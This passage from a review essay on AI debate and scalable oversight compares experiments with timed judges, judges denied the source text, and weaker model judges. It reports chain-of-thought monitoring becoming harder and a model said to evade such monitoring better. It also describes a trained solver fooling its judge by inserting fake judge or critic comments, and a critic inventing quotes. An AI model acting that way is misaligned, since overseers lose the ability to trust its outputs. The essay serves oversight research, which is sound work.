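The problem may get worse. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) studied how well OpenAI's models reason without writing anything down, and how well they control what they do write. Better training on ordinary text and some changes of architecture made the models better at unwritten reasoning, while reinforcement learning and training on text written by models could increase their control over what they write. These abilities are imperfect measures of how hard a model is to monitor, but Pachocki and colleagues conclude that monitoring will become harder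 as models become more intelligent. OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra, which it describes as better than GPT-6 Astra at evading this kind of monitoring in some tests (quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*).

Fortune (2026) reports a related worry about the design of GPT-6 Astra, which uses looped Transformers. These networks pass information through the same layers repeatedly, so they can do more computation before writing a word. The safety experts Fortune interviewed worried less about Astra itself than that other companies would follow its example and take the technique further, until people could no longer follow a model's reasoning at all.

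This supports the claim that overseers lack knowledge, but it doesn't fit the experiments with stories well. In a QuALITY debate, both debaters have read the story, and either can quote it. If Astra held back on a test, perhaps no one else would know. Another copy of Astra might be able to guess, but it would have no certified record of the unwritten reasoning to show the judge. This case resembles Irving and colleagues' unrevealed coin more than their photograph of a cat. OpenAI's overview calls for ways to audit models beyond the chain of thought. Debate about a model's intentions would probably need such tools too, because they might supply evidence that the debaters could not fake.

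### An ignorant judge who can think

Hiding the source text is open to the same objection as limiting the judge's time. Once judges see the right paragraph, they understand it as well as the debaters do, whereas a human overseeing a superhuman system might not understand the relevant evidence even after seeing it.

Khan and colleagues' analysis of mistakes suggests that their judges rarely lacked understanding. The researchers read the transcripts of all 161 wrong judgments that people made in the final test, sometimes recording more than one cause for a mistake. In 67% of the mistaken debate judgments, the debater with the correct answer had chosen poor quotes. Judges had misread or overlooked something in 25%, and had made an invalid leap of logic in only 2%. In 74% of the mistaken consultancy judgments, the consultant had defended the wrong answer and kept the key evidence from the judge.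 Invalid logic contributed to 4%.

A further test with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge supports the same conclusion. The judge was most accurate when it saw only quotes, less accurate when it saw quotes with arguments, and least accurate when it saw only arguments. If it had needed help understanding the story, the arguments should have improved its accuracy, but they mostly helped the side that was wrong. Of the sixteen human judges who answered a questionnaire, 81% said they relied mainly on quotes.

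Khan and colleagues' comparison of two judges also shows that ignorance and weakness are different. GPT-3.5-Turbo, an older and less capable model, had the same access to the stories as GPT-4-Turbo but judged the same debates less accurately. Its accuracy fell significantly when debates ran beyond two rounds, while GPT-4-Turbo's stayed high. Hiding the text made both models ignorant, but it did not show how a judge copes with arguments that are too hard to follow.

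Irving and colleagues describe such a case, in which two systems debate a proof thousands of pages long, in an area of mathematics that the judge has never studied. One system says a particular lemma is the first mistake, and the other replies that the lemma follows trivially from an earlier theorem. The judge can see every page, including the lemma and the theorem, but doesn't know what most of the words mean. Showing a QuALITY judge the decisive passage usually settles the question, but showing this judge the lemma only starts the next stage of the debate.

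Later papers have sometimes blurred this difference. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) describes Michael and colleagues' hidden stories as creating a "capability gap" between debaters and judge. The term is fair if having read something counts as a capability, but it shouldn't suggest that their judges reasoned less well than their debaters.

Supporters of hidden texts can reply that concealment is dangerous in itself. The consultants who misled Khan and colleagues' judges did so mainly by leaving out quotes that the judges would have understood. A superhuman system could do the same to an overseer of any intelligence. An oversight method that can't get a relevant fact out of a system that is hiding it is not ready for harder problems, so a hidden-text experiment is a reasonable first test. Passing it would not show that the overseer can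 use the facts it obtains.

Hidden stories also poorly represent knowledge that is hard to quote. Debaters in Michael and colleagues' experiment revealed only 3.5% of a story on average, because a few sentences usually contained the decisive evidence. But people and models also learn from thousands of examples, and often can't point to the ones that matter. A native speaker may be certain that a sentence sounds wrong without knowing any rule that it breaks. Michael and colleagues mention linguistic knowledge and expert intuition as things a debater might be unable to justify briefly. Khan and colleagues have a similar concern about knowledge stored in a model's parameters, which no tool can easily quote or verify. Much of a superhuman system's advantage may come from this kind of knowledge. If so, a story that anyone can quote is too easy a test even of the gap in knowledge.

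Both teams admit that the gap they created is narrow. Michael and colleagues call it a "limited notion of expertise gap" and are unsure whether their result would hold for larger differences in knowledge, or for differences in reasoning and persuasion. Khan and colleagues note that their strong and weak parties differed only in access to information, whereas future systems may also reason better than their overseers. They recommend trying weaker judges again once better models exist, especially on hard questions such as those in GPQA.

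## The case for using a real difference in ability instead

A judge working under a time limit could usually find the answer with more time, and a judge who can't see the source text could find it by reading the text. Neither may be enough for someone overseeing a superhuman system. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, expect such a system to differ from people in mathematical and logical reasoning, creativity and factual knowledge. They conclude that the gap between judge and AI in an experiment should "ideally arise from differences in various capabilities, not only information asymmetry".

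An ability gap also lets experimenters test Irving and colleagues' hope that debaters will narrow their disagreement to a point small enough for a weaker judge to check. Experiments that hide a story from the judge hardly test this, because the judge usually needs only the right quote.

### Debate with and without hidden text

Kenton and colleagues' 2024 study covered both kinds of gap. They sampled 128 questions from each of nine sets and cut each question to two options. In three sets, they hid material from the judge: QuALITY's stories, BoolQ's Wikipedia articles, and experts' explanations of the answers to GPQA's graduate-level science questions. They hid nothing in five others: MMLU's exam questions, TruthfulQA's questions about common misconceptions, PrOntoQA's logic puzzles, GSM8K's grade-school maths problems, and GPQA again without the explanations. The ninth set, MMMU, has college-level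 questions with images, which the judge could also see.

The strongest model in the study, Google's Gemini Pro 1.5, played the debaters and the consultant. The judges were Pro 1.5 itself and three weaker models (Gemini Pro 1.0, GPT-3.5 and Gemma 7B, the weakest). Kenton and colleagues compared debate with consultancy and with direct answering, in which the judge sees only the question and the two options. The table compares how judges did with debate and with direct answering.

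| Judge | Source text hidden | Nothing hidden, text only | Nothing hidden, with images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | No better | Worse | Not tested |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better (p = 0.037) | Not tested |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | Better | No significant difference (p = 0.1) | Not tested |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 | Better | Worse | No significant difference (p = 0.11) |

GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro 1.0 are probably the most informative judges, because Gemma 7B seems to have been too weak to learn much from a debate and Pro 1.5 was no weaker than the debaters. With the text hidden, debate helped both GPT-3.5 and Pro 1.0. With nothing hidden, it helped GPT-3.5 slightly and had no clear benefit for Pro 1.0. The benefit to GPT-3.5 is uncertain, because at least one of four comparisons would produce a p-value that low by chance about one time in seven.

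Much of debate's advantage with hidden text comes from the weakness of the baseline. A judge who has never seen the article mostly has to guess, so almost any genuine evidence helps. Kenton and colleagues also let the judges read the article without a debate, and all four were more accurate that way than with any other method, so debate recovered only part of the accuracy lost by hiding the text. When the text is hidden, a judge answering alone has less information than a judge in a debate, so a higher score with debate doesn't show that the judge weighed the arguments well. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) call this the weak baseline problem in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*.

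The comparison is imperfect. Apart from GPQA, the sets with a hidden text covered different subjects from the sets without one, and a judge who already gets many questions right unaided has less room to improve. Kenton and colleagues also suspect that their judges' training favoured direct answering, since models get far more practice at answering questions than at judging debates. If so, a judge trained to judge debates might benefit more from them.

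Debate's advantage over consultancy was more consistent, with judges more accurate under debate in all three groups of tasks. But a consultant who has to defend the wrong answer half the time is easy to beat, as Kenton and colleagues admit. They therefore looked separately at cases where Pro 1.5 argued for the answer it would have chosen itself. It chose correctly on 88% of questions with hidden text, 84% of the other text questions and 71% of those with images. Judges were about as likely to agree with the consultant when it had chosen wrongly as when it had chosen correctly. With an opponent present, they rejected many more of the wrong choices, though they also rejected more of the right ones. An opponent can therefore be useful even when there is no hidden evidence to reveal.

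Judges also made different kinds of mistakes when nothing was hidden. Kenton and colleagues read 24 debates that Pro 1.5 had misjudged, half of them about PrOntoQA's logic puzzles. In 11 of those 12, the judge had made a logical error, often after the honest debater had pointed out the flaw in the other side's argument. In Khan and colleagues' debates about hidden stories, invalid logic contributed to only 2% of human judges' mistakes.

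The sample is small, and logical errors are to be expected on logic puzzles. On TruthfulQA, by contrast, half of the 12 mistakes came from ambiguous questions. The judge was also as capable as the debaters, so an ability gap can't explain the errors. But an overseer of a superhuman system could easily make the same mistake, siding with the liar despite seeing both the evidence and the correct objection. A hidden-text experiment with capable judges will rarely produce this mistake.

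### Judges who check the critic

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, found larger gains without hiding anything, but only for some pairs of models. In their version of debate, a proposer writes a solution to a problem and argues for it, and a critic decides whether to agree. The judge sees the problem, the solution and the arguments, and decides whether the solution is correct. In their version of consultancy, there is no critic, and the proposer argues for its own solution rather than a randomly assigned answer, which makes this a fairer baseline than ordinary consultancy.

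Elasky and colleagues used 976 programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver has to infer a rule from a few coloured grids and apply it to a new one. They measured judges with a score called macro-F1. For either verdict ("correct" or "incorrect"),

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

where TP is the number of times the judge gave that verdict rightly, FP the number of times the judge gave it wrongly, and FN the number of times the judge should have given it but didn't. Macro-F1 is the average of the two F1 scores. If 70% of the solutions are right, a judge who accepts everything has an accuracy of 70% but a macro-F1 of only 0.41.

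| Task | Debater | Judge | Problems solved alone, debater and judge | Change in macro-F1 from consultancy to debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7%, 65.2% | +14.0 points |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65.2%, 52.0% | −0.2 points |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 67.7%, 59.0% | +1.4 points |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5%, 12.5% | +14.0 points |
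| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.5%, 28.8% | +15.7 points |

Of the five changes, only the three large gains are statistically significant. The first gain depends partly on the wording of the judge's instructions, since it fell to 7.3 points when Elasky and colleagues simplified them.

The critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones in the three pairs that benefited, and about equally good at it in the other two. This is a narrower advantage than being better at the task. Every debater in the table solved more problems than its judge, but a critic that can't spot wrong solutions any better than the judge has nothing useful to add.

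The judge also has to check what the critic claims. Elasky and colleagues examined correct verdicts for signs that the judge had worked through the problem itself. In the three successful pairs, judges did this in 78% to 100% of cases, with or without a critic. In the unsuccessful pairs, they did it less often when there was a critic. The rate for gpt-oss-20B fell from 67–82% in consultancies to 16–31% in debates, where it mostly summarized what the two sides had said.

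The benefit came mainly from rejecting bad solutions. In the successful pairs, judges accepted wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often with a critic, and rejected right ones about as often as before. This matters for training because rewarding a wrong solution reinforces flawed work. Almost all of the benefit came from the critic's first message, and further rounds of rebuttal changed very few verdicts. These results therefore support criticism more than extended debate.

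With only five pairs, it is hard to tell which condition mattered, because both held in the same three pairs and failed in the same two. The successful pairs also contained the most capable models. Even without these data, it is plausible that a critic must be better than the judge at spotting errors, but the data would also fit the simpler claim that debate works for capable models.

### Training under a weaker judge

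All of these experiments used finished models. Oversight is also supposed to guide training, and a method that works on a finished model could fail when the model has thousands of chances to learn what its judge gets wrong. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, August 2026) tested this with reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), which works like RLHF except that a model supplies the ratings.

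Kenton and colleagues trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style maths problems. The judge was a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which did not change during training. It read each solution eight times and voted each time on whether to accept it. If a fraction r of the votes accepted the solution, the solver earned r, and the critic, when there was one, earned 1 − r. The same model learned both roles. They had an answer key, but used it only for measurement.

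Without a critic, the solver's accuracy on new problems peaked at 72.6% and then fell, while its reward kept rising. It had learned to fool the judge, often by inserting comments that pretended to come from the judge or a critic. Thirty per cent of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained this trick. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level. A model that trained directly on the answer key reached 77.3%, so the critic closed about 45% of the remaining gap:

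(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) ≈ 0.45

Two percentage points is a modest gain. The stability probably matters more, because overseers without an answer key wouldn't know when to stop training before accuracy fell.

Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by turning off its hidden reasoning and limiting its written response to fewer than fifty words. The solver fooled this judge faster. Adding a critic helped, and letting the solver reply to the critic helped further, although the reply had made no difference with the stronger judge. The weaker judge seems to have needed more of the debate because it could do less of the reasoning itself.

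With the weakened judge, however, the critic still routinely invented quotes from the solution or falsely claimed that the solver had misread the problem. The judge often believed it, even though it had the whole solution and could have checked. A system that certified quotes would have caught the invented ones automatically, so an experiment with certified quotes could make debate look safer than it would be without certification. In early trials without a length limit, the critic also won almost every debate by writing more and more. The final design therefore limited critiques to 150 words, which also limited how well a critic could explain a subtle error.

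Another test by Kenton and colleagues shows how an ability gap differs from missing evidence. The critic learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones when they rewarded it for matching the answer key, but it improved only slowly when they rewarded it for convincing the judge of the right verdict. It could learn which solutions were wrong but had trouble convincing the judge, whereas a debater in a QuALITY experiment can often just quote the decisive line.

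### People who don't know the subject

The worry behind scalable oversight is mainly about people, although models are easy to test. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran five experiments with 507 people in total for *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, which the machine-learning conference NeurIPS has accepted. The paper covers ten scientific and technological developments, including supersonic aircraft, quantum computers and pictures of black holes. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides in three turns of up to 100 words each. In the main experiment, each person chose between two statements, read one debate about them and chose again.

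One pair of statements was about American policy in the 1970s. The true statement was that the United States had banned supersonic passenger flights, which constrained an existing market. The false one was that it had paid for exploratory research and then given up because supersonic flight was not viable.

About half of the people began with a false belief about the general topic, for instance that nobody had ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft. Carro and colleagues wanted this balance because an experiment with only well-informed people could hardly show that debate corrects mistakes, and in one with only misinformed people, anything that changed their minds would look like a success. They also asked people for an answer before the debate, which kept them from crediting debate with what people already knew. They chose obscure subjects partly so that people's false beliefs would be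 weak enough for a debate to have a fair chance of changing them.

In the main experiment, accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it (p = 0.028). With a consultant, accuracy did not change significantly (51.3% before, 48.8% after). This is the best evidence so far that debate can help people when nobody has hidden a text from them.

The 16-point figure may exaggerate the benefit of debate, because the debate group started well below 50% and people who guessed again would also have improved on average. Comparing final scores avoids this problem, and on that comparison debate leads consultancy by only nine points. The percentages fit groups of about 92 and 80 people, which are small enough that a nine-point difference could easily be chance. However, in two further experiments, people read a debate before discussing it with others, and their accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0%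 and from 50.5% to 54.3%. Neither rise was significant after correction for multiple tests, but all of these changes were in the same direction. Debate probably did help, perhaps by less than 16 points.

It is less clear that these people had the kind of ability gap that interests Kenton and colleagues. They could follow every sentence of the debate but lacked a fact about the 1970s. In that respect they resembled hidden-text judges, except that they had no certified quotes and had to decide whether a confident model was making things up. Carro and colleagues similarly suggest that debate may help most when it supplies information the judge lacks. Their result is encouraging for overseers who don't know enough, but it is weak evidence about overseers who can't follow the reasoning.

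Model judges gave mixed results on the same claims. Without any instructions about what to believe, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though this could be chance (p = 0.068), and three other commercial models showed no significant change. The small open model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, about the same as guessing. The training data for most of the commercial models probably included the facts, so debate could add little.

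To imitate people's false beliefs, Carro and colleagues instructed the models to hold either the true or the false view of each topic. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy then rose from 50.3% to 60.1% and GPT-4o's from 53.8% to 60.9%. Claude Sonnet 4 mostly kept the view it was given. Its accuracy rose from 91.4% to 93.4% when that view was true and fell from 13.1% to 8.1% when it was false. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that a model may defend its view only because it is obeying instructions. That possibility makes these results a poor guide to how a mistaken person would respond.

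### Problems with using weaker models

Experimenters can count the seconds a timed judge gets or the sentences a hidden-text judge sees, but a gap in ability has no obvious unit. The share of problems each model can solve is a natural measure, though in Elasky and colleagues' experiments it did not predict which judges would benefit from debate. Qwen3-4B gained nothing from debate with a solve rate 13 percentage points below its debater's, while Qwen3.5-35B gained a lot with a gap of 8.5 points.

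The number of parameters, the adjustable values inside a model, is also a poor measure of an overseer's ability. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained small models to win approval for their answers to grade-school maths problems. Three judges, each with seven or eight billion parameters, assessed the same model. Late in training, the judge from the Qwen family accepted 47% of wrong answers, the Llama judge 76% and the OLMo judge 89%.

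Wang also asked whether the gap between judge and trained model matters, or only the judge's own quality. In one comparison, a three-billion-parameter judge had a larger lead over the model it judged than a seven-billion-parameter judge had over a different model. The smaller judge still failed about 3.5 times sooner, which suggests that a judge's own quality matters more than the gap. However, nearly all of Wang's judges were at least as large as the models they judged, and twelve combinations were too few to separate the two explanations. If the judge's own quality does matter more, an experiment that reports only the gap omits the more important measurement.

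A separate problem is that the judge and the trained model in Kenton and colleagues' 2026 study have similar architectures and learned from similar data, so they may share blind spots that a person would not have. The similarity may also make the trained model's arguments easier for the weaker judge to follow than for a human. These effects work in opposite directions, and nobody knows which is larger. Kenton and colleagues reply that developers may well use each generation of models to judge the next, which would make a similar judge realistic. That is fair, but the experiment then represents a model overseeing another model, and people still have to decide whether to trust the overseeing model.

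Weaker models may also fail in ways that people don't. Carro and colleagues' least capable model judges lost accuracy after reading debates, while people gained accuracy, even though they were presumably further behind the debaters. A four-billion-parameter model can lose track of who said what in a short exchange. Most adults can keep track, but unlike the models, they hadn't already read about half the topics. Using a weak model as a stand-in for a person therefore risks underestimating how well the person can follow a debate and overestimating what they know.

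Giving only one side a tool might avoid some of these problems, because the experimenter can add or remove the tool without changing either model. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues gave some of their debaters a calculator and gave the judge, GPT-4o-mini, none. They measured how much a debater gains by telling the truth:

ASD = log p(true) − log p(false)

Here p(true) is the probability that the judge gives the right answer after an agent argues for it, and p(false) is the probability that the judge gives the wrong answer after an agent argues for that one. A protocol that rewards lying as much as telling the truth has an agent score difference (ASD) of zero.

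In practice, the score was based on squared errors, with a maximum of 2. On 100 grade-school maths questions, the judge scored 1.24 alone, between 1.37 and 1.42 with debate, and no more than 0.37 with consultancy. For debates in which both sides write at the same time, this means the judge's average probability for the right answer rose from about 81% to about 85%.

The calculator may have had little to do with this. The scores average over debaters with and without one. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues also asked for wrong answers based on conceptual mistakes rather than arithmetic errors, because debaters with calculators would rarely make arithmetic errors. A judge with a calculator might not have found the conceptual mistakes any faster. Tools are a promising way to create a gap in ability that experimenters can control, but only if the judge would need the tool to settle the question.

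### What this means for the other two designs

The results without hidden text make it harder to generalize from experiments that hide the text. Most of what Khan and colleagues' model judge gained from debate probably came from evidence that the experimenters had hidden from it. An overseer who can already see the evidence shouldn't expect a similar gain. Across the studies here, debate without a hidden text helped some judges a lot, did nothing for others and made a few worse.

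Hidden-text experiments still measure something that an overseer needs, and Carro and colleagues' results with people suggest that the benefit isn't limited to stories and certified quotes. But experimenters could make the test harder by hiding the text from a weaker judge. In Kenton and colleagues' 2024 study, Gemma 7B had no access to the articles, yet it did no better with debate than when answering alone. Lacking the articles was not enough for debate to help, because the judge also had to be able to use what the debaters revealed.

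The most useful finding for timed experiments is that some judges stop checking claims once a critic has spoken. If the time limit is too short to check claims against the source text, the judge can only decide whom to believe, and the experiment no longer tests whether criticism helps people find errors. Experimenters should therefore record how often timed judges check a claim and how often they are right.

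A time limit and an ability gap are also less distinct for models than for people. In 2026, Kenton and colleagues weakened their judge by allowing the same model less reasoning, which is close to imposing a time limit. The judge became easier to fool, much as a less capable one would be. This gives some support to using time limits as a substitute for weakness, at least when the judge is a model and more reasoning would solve the task.

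There is still no good test of whether hurried people make the same mistakes as people who lack expertise. Carro and colleagues' participants lacked facts, and the judges in the other studies were all models. Experimenters would have to give the same debates about the same visible evidence to experts under a time limit and to non-experts with plenty of time.

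## Why debate failed with timed judges and succeeded with judges who could not read the text

Between 2022 and 2023, overlapping teams based mostly at New York University ran three studies in which some people argued about QuALITY questions and others judged. In the first two, judges could read the story behind each question for a limited time, and arguments did not make them more accurate. In the third, judges could not read the story and were right more often in debates than in consultancies.

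These results may not mean that debate works for judges who lack information and fails for judges who lack time. The studies also differed in how long the debates lasted, who judged them, how the researchers chose the questions and, most importantly, what they compared debate with.

### One argument for each side

For the first study, published in April 2022, Parrish and colleagues hired 14 freelance writers to read the passages and argue for one of two answers to each question. Each argument could be up to 500 characters long and included one to three quotes from the passage. The two arguments on a question were independent, so neither replied to the other.

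The judges were 194 workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. They could read the question and the two answers for as long as they liked before starting a 90-second clock. In one condition they then saw only the passage, in another they also saw both sides' quotes, and in a third they saw the passage, the quotes and the arguments. Workers rotated through the conditions but never judged the same question in more than one.

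Each QuALITY question has three wrong options, and the researchers wanted one that a writer could plausibly defend. They chose options that had fooled most hurried readers, that most careful readers had called the best distractor, or both. The table shows the judges' accuracy.

| Why the researchers chose the wrong option | Passage alone | Passage and quotes | Passage, quotes and arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
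| It met both criteria | 68.0% | 73.3% | 71.7% |
| It fooled hurried readers | 70.2% | 74.0% | 71.2% |
| Careful readers called it the best distractor | 62.5% | 72.3% | 67.7% |

In every row, judges did best with quotes and no arguments. Adding arguments to the quotes lowered accuracy by 1.6 to 4.6 percentage points, but judges who had both did 1.0 to 5.2 points better than judges who had only the passage. The study therefore found no benefit from the arguments, though the arguments and quotes together may have helped a little. This matters for the comparison with Michael and colleagues' study, because they count the quotes as part of the debate.

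### Adding a reply and more time

Independent arguments leave out the main reason to expect debate to work, which is that each side can expose the other's mistakes. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) therefore added counter-arguments in October, hiring new writers to attack the arguments from April. In a sample from four passages, 90% of the counter-arguments for the right answer and 85% of those for the wrong one clearly responded to the argument they attacked.

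This time the judges were freelancers whom the researchers had interviewed through writing exercises. Thirty-two took part in a pilot, and the 16 who were most accurate after seeing the passage went on to the main experiment. They had five minutes for each of two judgments, the first after the opening arguments and the second after the counter-arguments. In the comparison condition, judges saw the passage and the quotes without the arguments. The researchers did not test the passage alone because the April study had already shown that quotes help.

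Judges answered on a seven-point slider and could abstain by leaving it in the middle. At first, the bonuses made abstaining worthwhile for a judge who was less than 60% sure. The judges were more confident than the researchers expected, so a second set of bonuses raised the threshold to 75%. The table gives the percentages of right and wrong answers, and the rest are abstentions.

| Abstain unless | Judgment | Quotes only: right, wrong | Quotes and arguments: right, wrong |
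|---|---|---|---|
| 60% sure | First | 74.8%, 17.1% | 72.8%, 20.4% |
| 60% sure | Second | 74.8%, 17.5% | 72.2%, 20.7% |
| 75% sure | First | 63.3%, 13.7% | 60.6%, 13.3% |
| 75% sure | Second | 66.7%, 13.7% | 64.7%, 13.3% |

Under the first set of bonuses, judges were right about 75% of the time without arguments and 72% to 73% of the time with them. None of the differences between judges with and without arguments was statistically significant, but with only 16 judges, the study could easily have missed an effect of a few points in either direction. There is also no sign that counter-arguments helped. Judges were no more accurate after reading them than after the opening arguments, except under the second set of bonuses. Their accuracy improved there, but judges who saw only quotes improved by about as much.

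Poorly written arguments are an unlikely explanation for debate's failure with timed judges. The researchers rated a sample of the arguments and counter-arguments out of ten. The averages were all above seven, and they were slightly higher for the right answer. The researchers also noticed that some questions asked for an interpretation, such as the mood of a story, and that both answers to such questions could be partly right. They suspect that these questions make reading comprehension an especially difficult test for debate.

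### Debates about a story the judge could not read

Michael and colleagues had 19 people serve as both debaters and judges. Twelve were undergraduates on the university's debate team, six were researchers on the project and one was a master's student with experience in Jewish legal argument. After each round, the judge could ask questions, request longer quotes or tell a debater which point needed an answer. The researchers also ran debates and consultancies in which GPT-4 played the expert and a person judged.

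| Expert | Method | Sessions | Judge's accuracy | Average rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | Debate | 154 | 84% | 2.7 |
| People | Consultancy | 96 | 74% | 4.0 |
| GPT-4 | Debate | 87 | 78% | 3.8 |
| GPT-4 | Consultancy | 76 | 80% | 4.2 |

With human experts, debate's ten-point advantage is barely statistically significant (p = 0.04, or 0.049 after allowing for differences between judges). The data are compatible with a true advantage of anywhere from about zero to 21 points, and if judges had got one more debate wrong, the p-value would have risen to about 0.06. The timing of the sessions may also have favoured debate. The team began collecting debates in February 2023 but developed consultancy only in June, which gave many judges more practice with debates.

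Khan and colleagues make the result more credible because they found the same advantage with different judges and with language models as debaters. The evidence for the advantage was clear when judges only read a finished transcript (p = 0.001) and marginal when judges could ask questions (p = 0.048).

In Michael and colleagues' own experiment, however, debate had no advantage when GPT-4 was the expert, partly because GPT-4 was bad at defending wrong answers. Judges were right in 87% of the consultancies in which it defended the wrong answer, compared with 74% when it defended the right answer and 60% when a human defended the wrong one. GPT-4 was also a weak debater. It used about a quarter of its quote allowance, and 35% of its quoted text in debates repeated earlier quotes, compared with 3% for people.

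The judges in the GPT-4 sessions could not read the story either, and debate still did no better than consultancy. This is evidence against the idea that debate succeeded elsewhere because the text was hidden.

The researchers also examined every session with human experts in which the judge was wrong. Their percentages imply that there were 24 such debates and 25 such consultancies. A session could have several causes of error.

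- In 46% of the mistaken debates, the honest debater failed to use important evidence.
- In 38%, the judge missed a clear argument from the honest debater.
- In 33%, the judge stopped after a single round or immediately after switching sides, so nobody could challenge the judge's final reasoning.
- In 52% of the mistaken consultancies, the judge could not get the key evidence out of a consultant who was defending the wrong answer.

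Michael and colleagues therefore expect debate to improve and consultancy to get worse as experts become more skilled. Their expectation fits the results, since accuracy was higher with human experts than with GPT-4 in debates (84% against 78%) and lower in consultancies (74% against 80%). But neither difference is significant, and a more skilled honest debater would presumably face a more skilled liar.

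### Whether timed judges ignored the arguments

Michael and colleagues suggest three reasons why they succeeded where the earlier studies had failed. Their debaters had to keep defending their claims for as long as the judge wanted, their judges could ask questions, and their judges could not read the story. They suspect that a timed judge pays little attention to the arguments because they add little to what the judge learns by skimming the passage.

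They describe both earlier studies as giving judges 90 seconds, but the October study gave judges five minutes per judgment. With five minutes, a judge can learn more from the passage, which leaves less for the arguments to add. But the judge also has time to read the arguments, so lack of time is a less convincing reason for ignoring them.

Some evidence from the April study supports the suspicion. The median judge took 54 seconds when shown only quotes and 57 seconds when shown quotes and arguments. Two full-length arguments would take about 40 seconds to read at normal speed, so many judges must have skipped the arguments or spent less time on everything else. In a survey of 91 workers, 21 said they had ignored the arguments from the start or given up on them after finding them misleading. Workers who read the quotes were more accurate than those who did not, but reading the arguments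 made no such difference.

However, 51 of the 91 reported using the arguments, and the arguments influenced the judges' choices. For every ten extra words in an argument, judges were 1.2 percentage points more likely to choose the answer it defended. In October, under the first set of bonuses, judges with arguments gave more wrong answers and were more often confident in them. That difference could be chance, but it would be unexpected if the judges had ignored the arguments. It is just as plausible that they paid attention to the arguments and were misled about as often as they were helped.

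A time limit doesn't stop people from using help. The readers in Bowman and colleagues' five-minute experiment could have skimmed the story and ignored the chatbot, but they used it and became much more accurate. The chatbot was meant to help, whereas half of the arguments in a debate are for the wrong answer. The result suggests that timed judges use help when they find it worth their time.

### Other differences between the studies

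None of the three studies changed only the restriction on the judge. The table lists the main differences.

| | Parrish and colleagues, April 2022 | Parrish and colleagues, October 2022 | Michael and colleagues, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the story | All of it, for 90 seconds | All of it, for five minutes per judgment | Only the quotes that debaters chose |
| Length of debate | One argument per side | One argument and one counter-argument per side | As many rounds as the judge wanted |
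| Questions from the judge | No | No | Yes |
| Judges | 194 online workers | 16 freelancers, selected from 32 | 19 people, mostly student debaters |
| Judges' pay | $0.15 per question, plus $0.40 if right | Bonuses that depended on accuracy and confidence | Hourly pay, with a leaderboard |
| Questions | Wrong options that had tempted hurried or careful readers | Questions from the April study | Hard questions that every careful reader got right and that needed more than a sentence or two of context |
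| What debate had to beat | The passage alone, or with quotes | The passage with quotes | Consultancy |

Later work makes some of these differences less likely to be the whole explanation. Khan and colleagues found that debate beat consultancy even when the number of rounds was fixed and the judge asked no questions. Experience in competitive debate also seems unnecessary, since their judges were hired annotators, although the researchers had screened them.

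The choice of judges in the October study deserves more suspicion. The researchers kept the people who were most accurate when they could see the passage. This was a sensible way to exclude careless workers, but it also favoured people who could find answers in a story quickly and who probably needed the arguments least.

The choice of questions could matter for a similar reason. Michael and colleagues dropped questions that needed little context, which are the ones a timed judge has the best chance of answering with a quick search. They also kept only questions whose answers every careful reader agreed on, which should have removed many disputes about interpretation. In the April study, judges with only the passage scored 70.2% on one group of questions and 62.5% on another, so the choice of questions alone can move the baseline by almost eight points.

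The writers' pay differed too. In April, a writer earned $0.10 for each judge who chose a right answer the writer had defended, and $0.50 for each judge who chose a wrong one. In October, the bonuses were $0.20 and $0.75. The researchers wanted to compensate writers for the harder task, but this also gave them more reason to work hard on misleading arguments. Michael and colleagues, by contrast, scored both debaters by the same rule.

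### Why the comparison matters most

Whether debate seems to help depends heavily on how often the judge would have been right without it. Let u be the judge's accuracy without help. Suppose that help corrects a fraction r of the answers the judge would have got wrong, and spoils a fraction s of those the judge would have got right. Then

change in accuracy = (1 − u)r − us

and help improves accuracy only if

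r / s > u / (1 − u)

Without help, a hidden-text judge choosing between two answers has to guess, so u is about 0.5 and the right-hand side is 1. Debate therefore helps this judge as long as it corrects wrong guesses more often than it turns right guesses into wrong ones.

In October, judges with the passage and quotes were right about 75% of the time, which is three right answers for every wrong one. To break even, arguments had to be three times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to change a right answer to a wrong one. For a judge with only the passage, who was right about 68% of the time, they would have to be about twice as likely.

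Suppose the arguments correct 40% of wrong answers and spoil 20% of right ones. They would raise a hidden-text judge from 50% to 60%, but lower a timed judge from 75% to 70%. (In reality, r and s would also depend on the restriction, since a judge who can check a claim in the story may be harder to mislead.)

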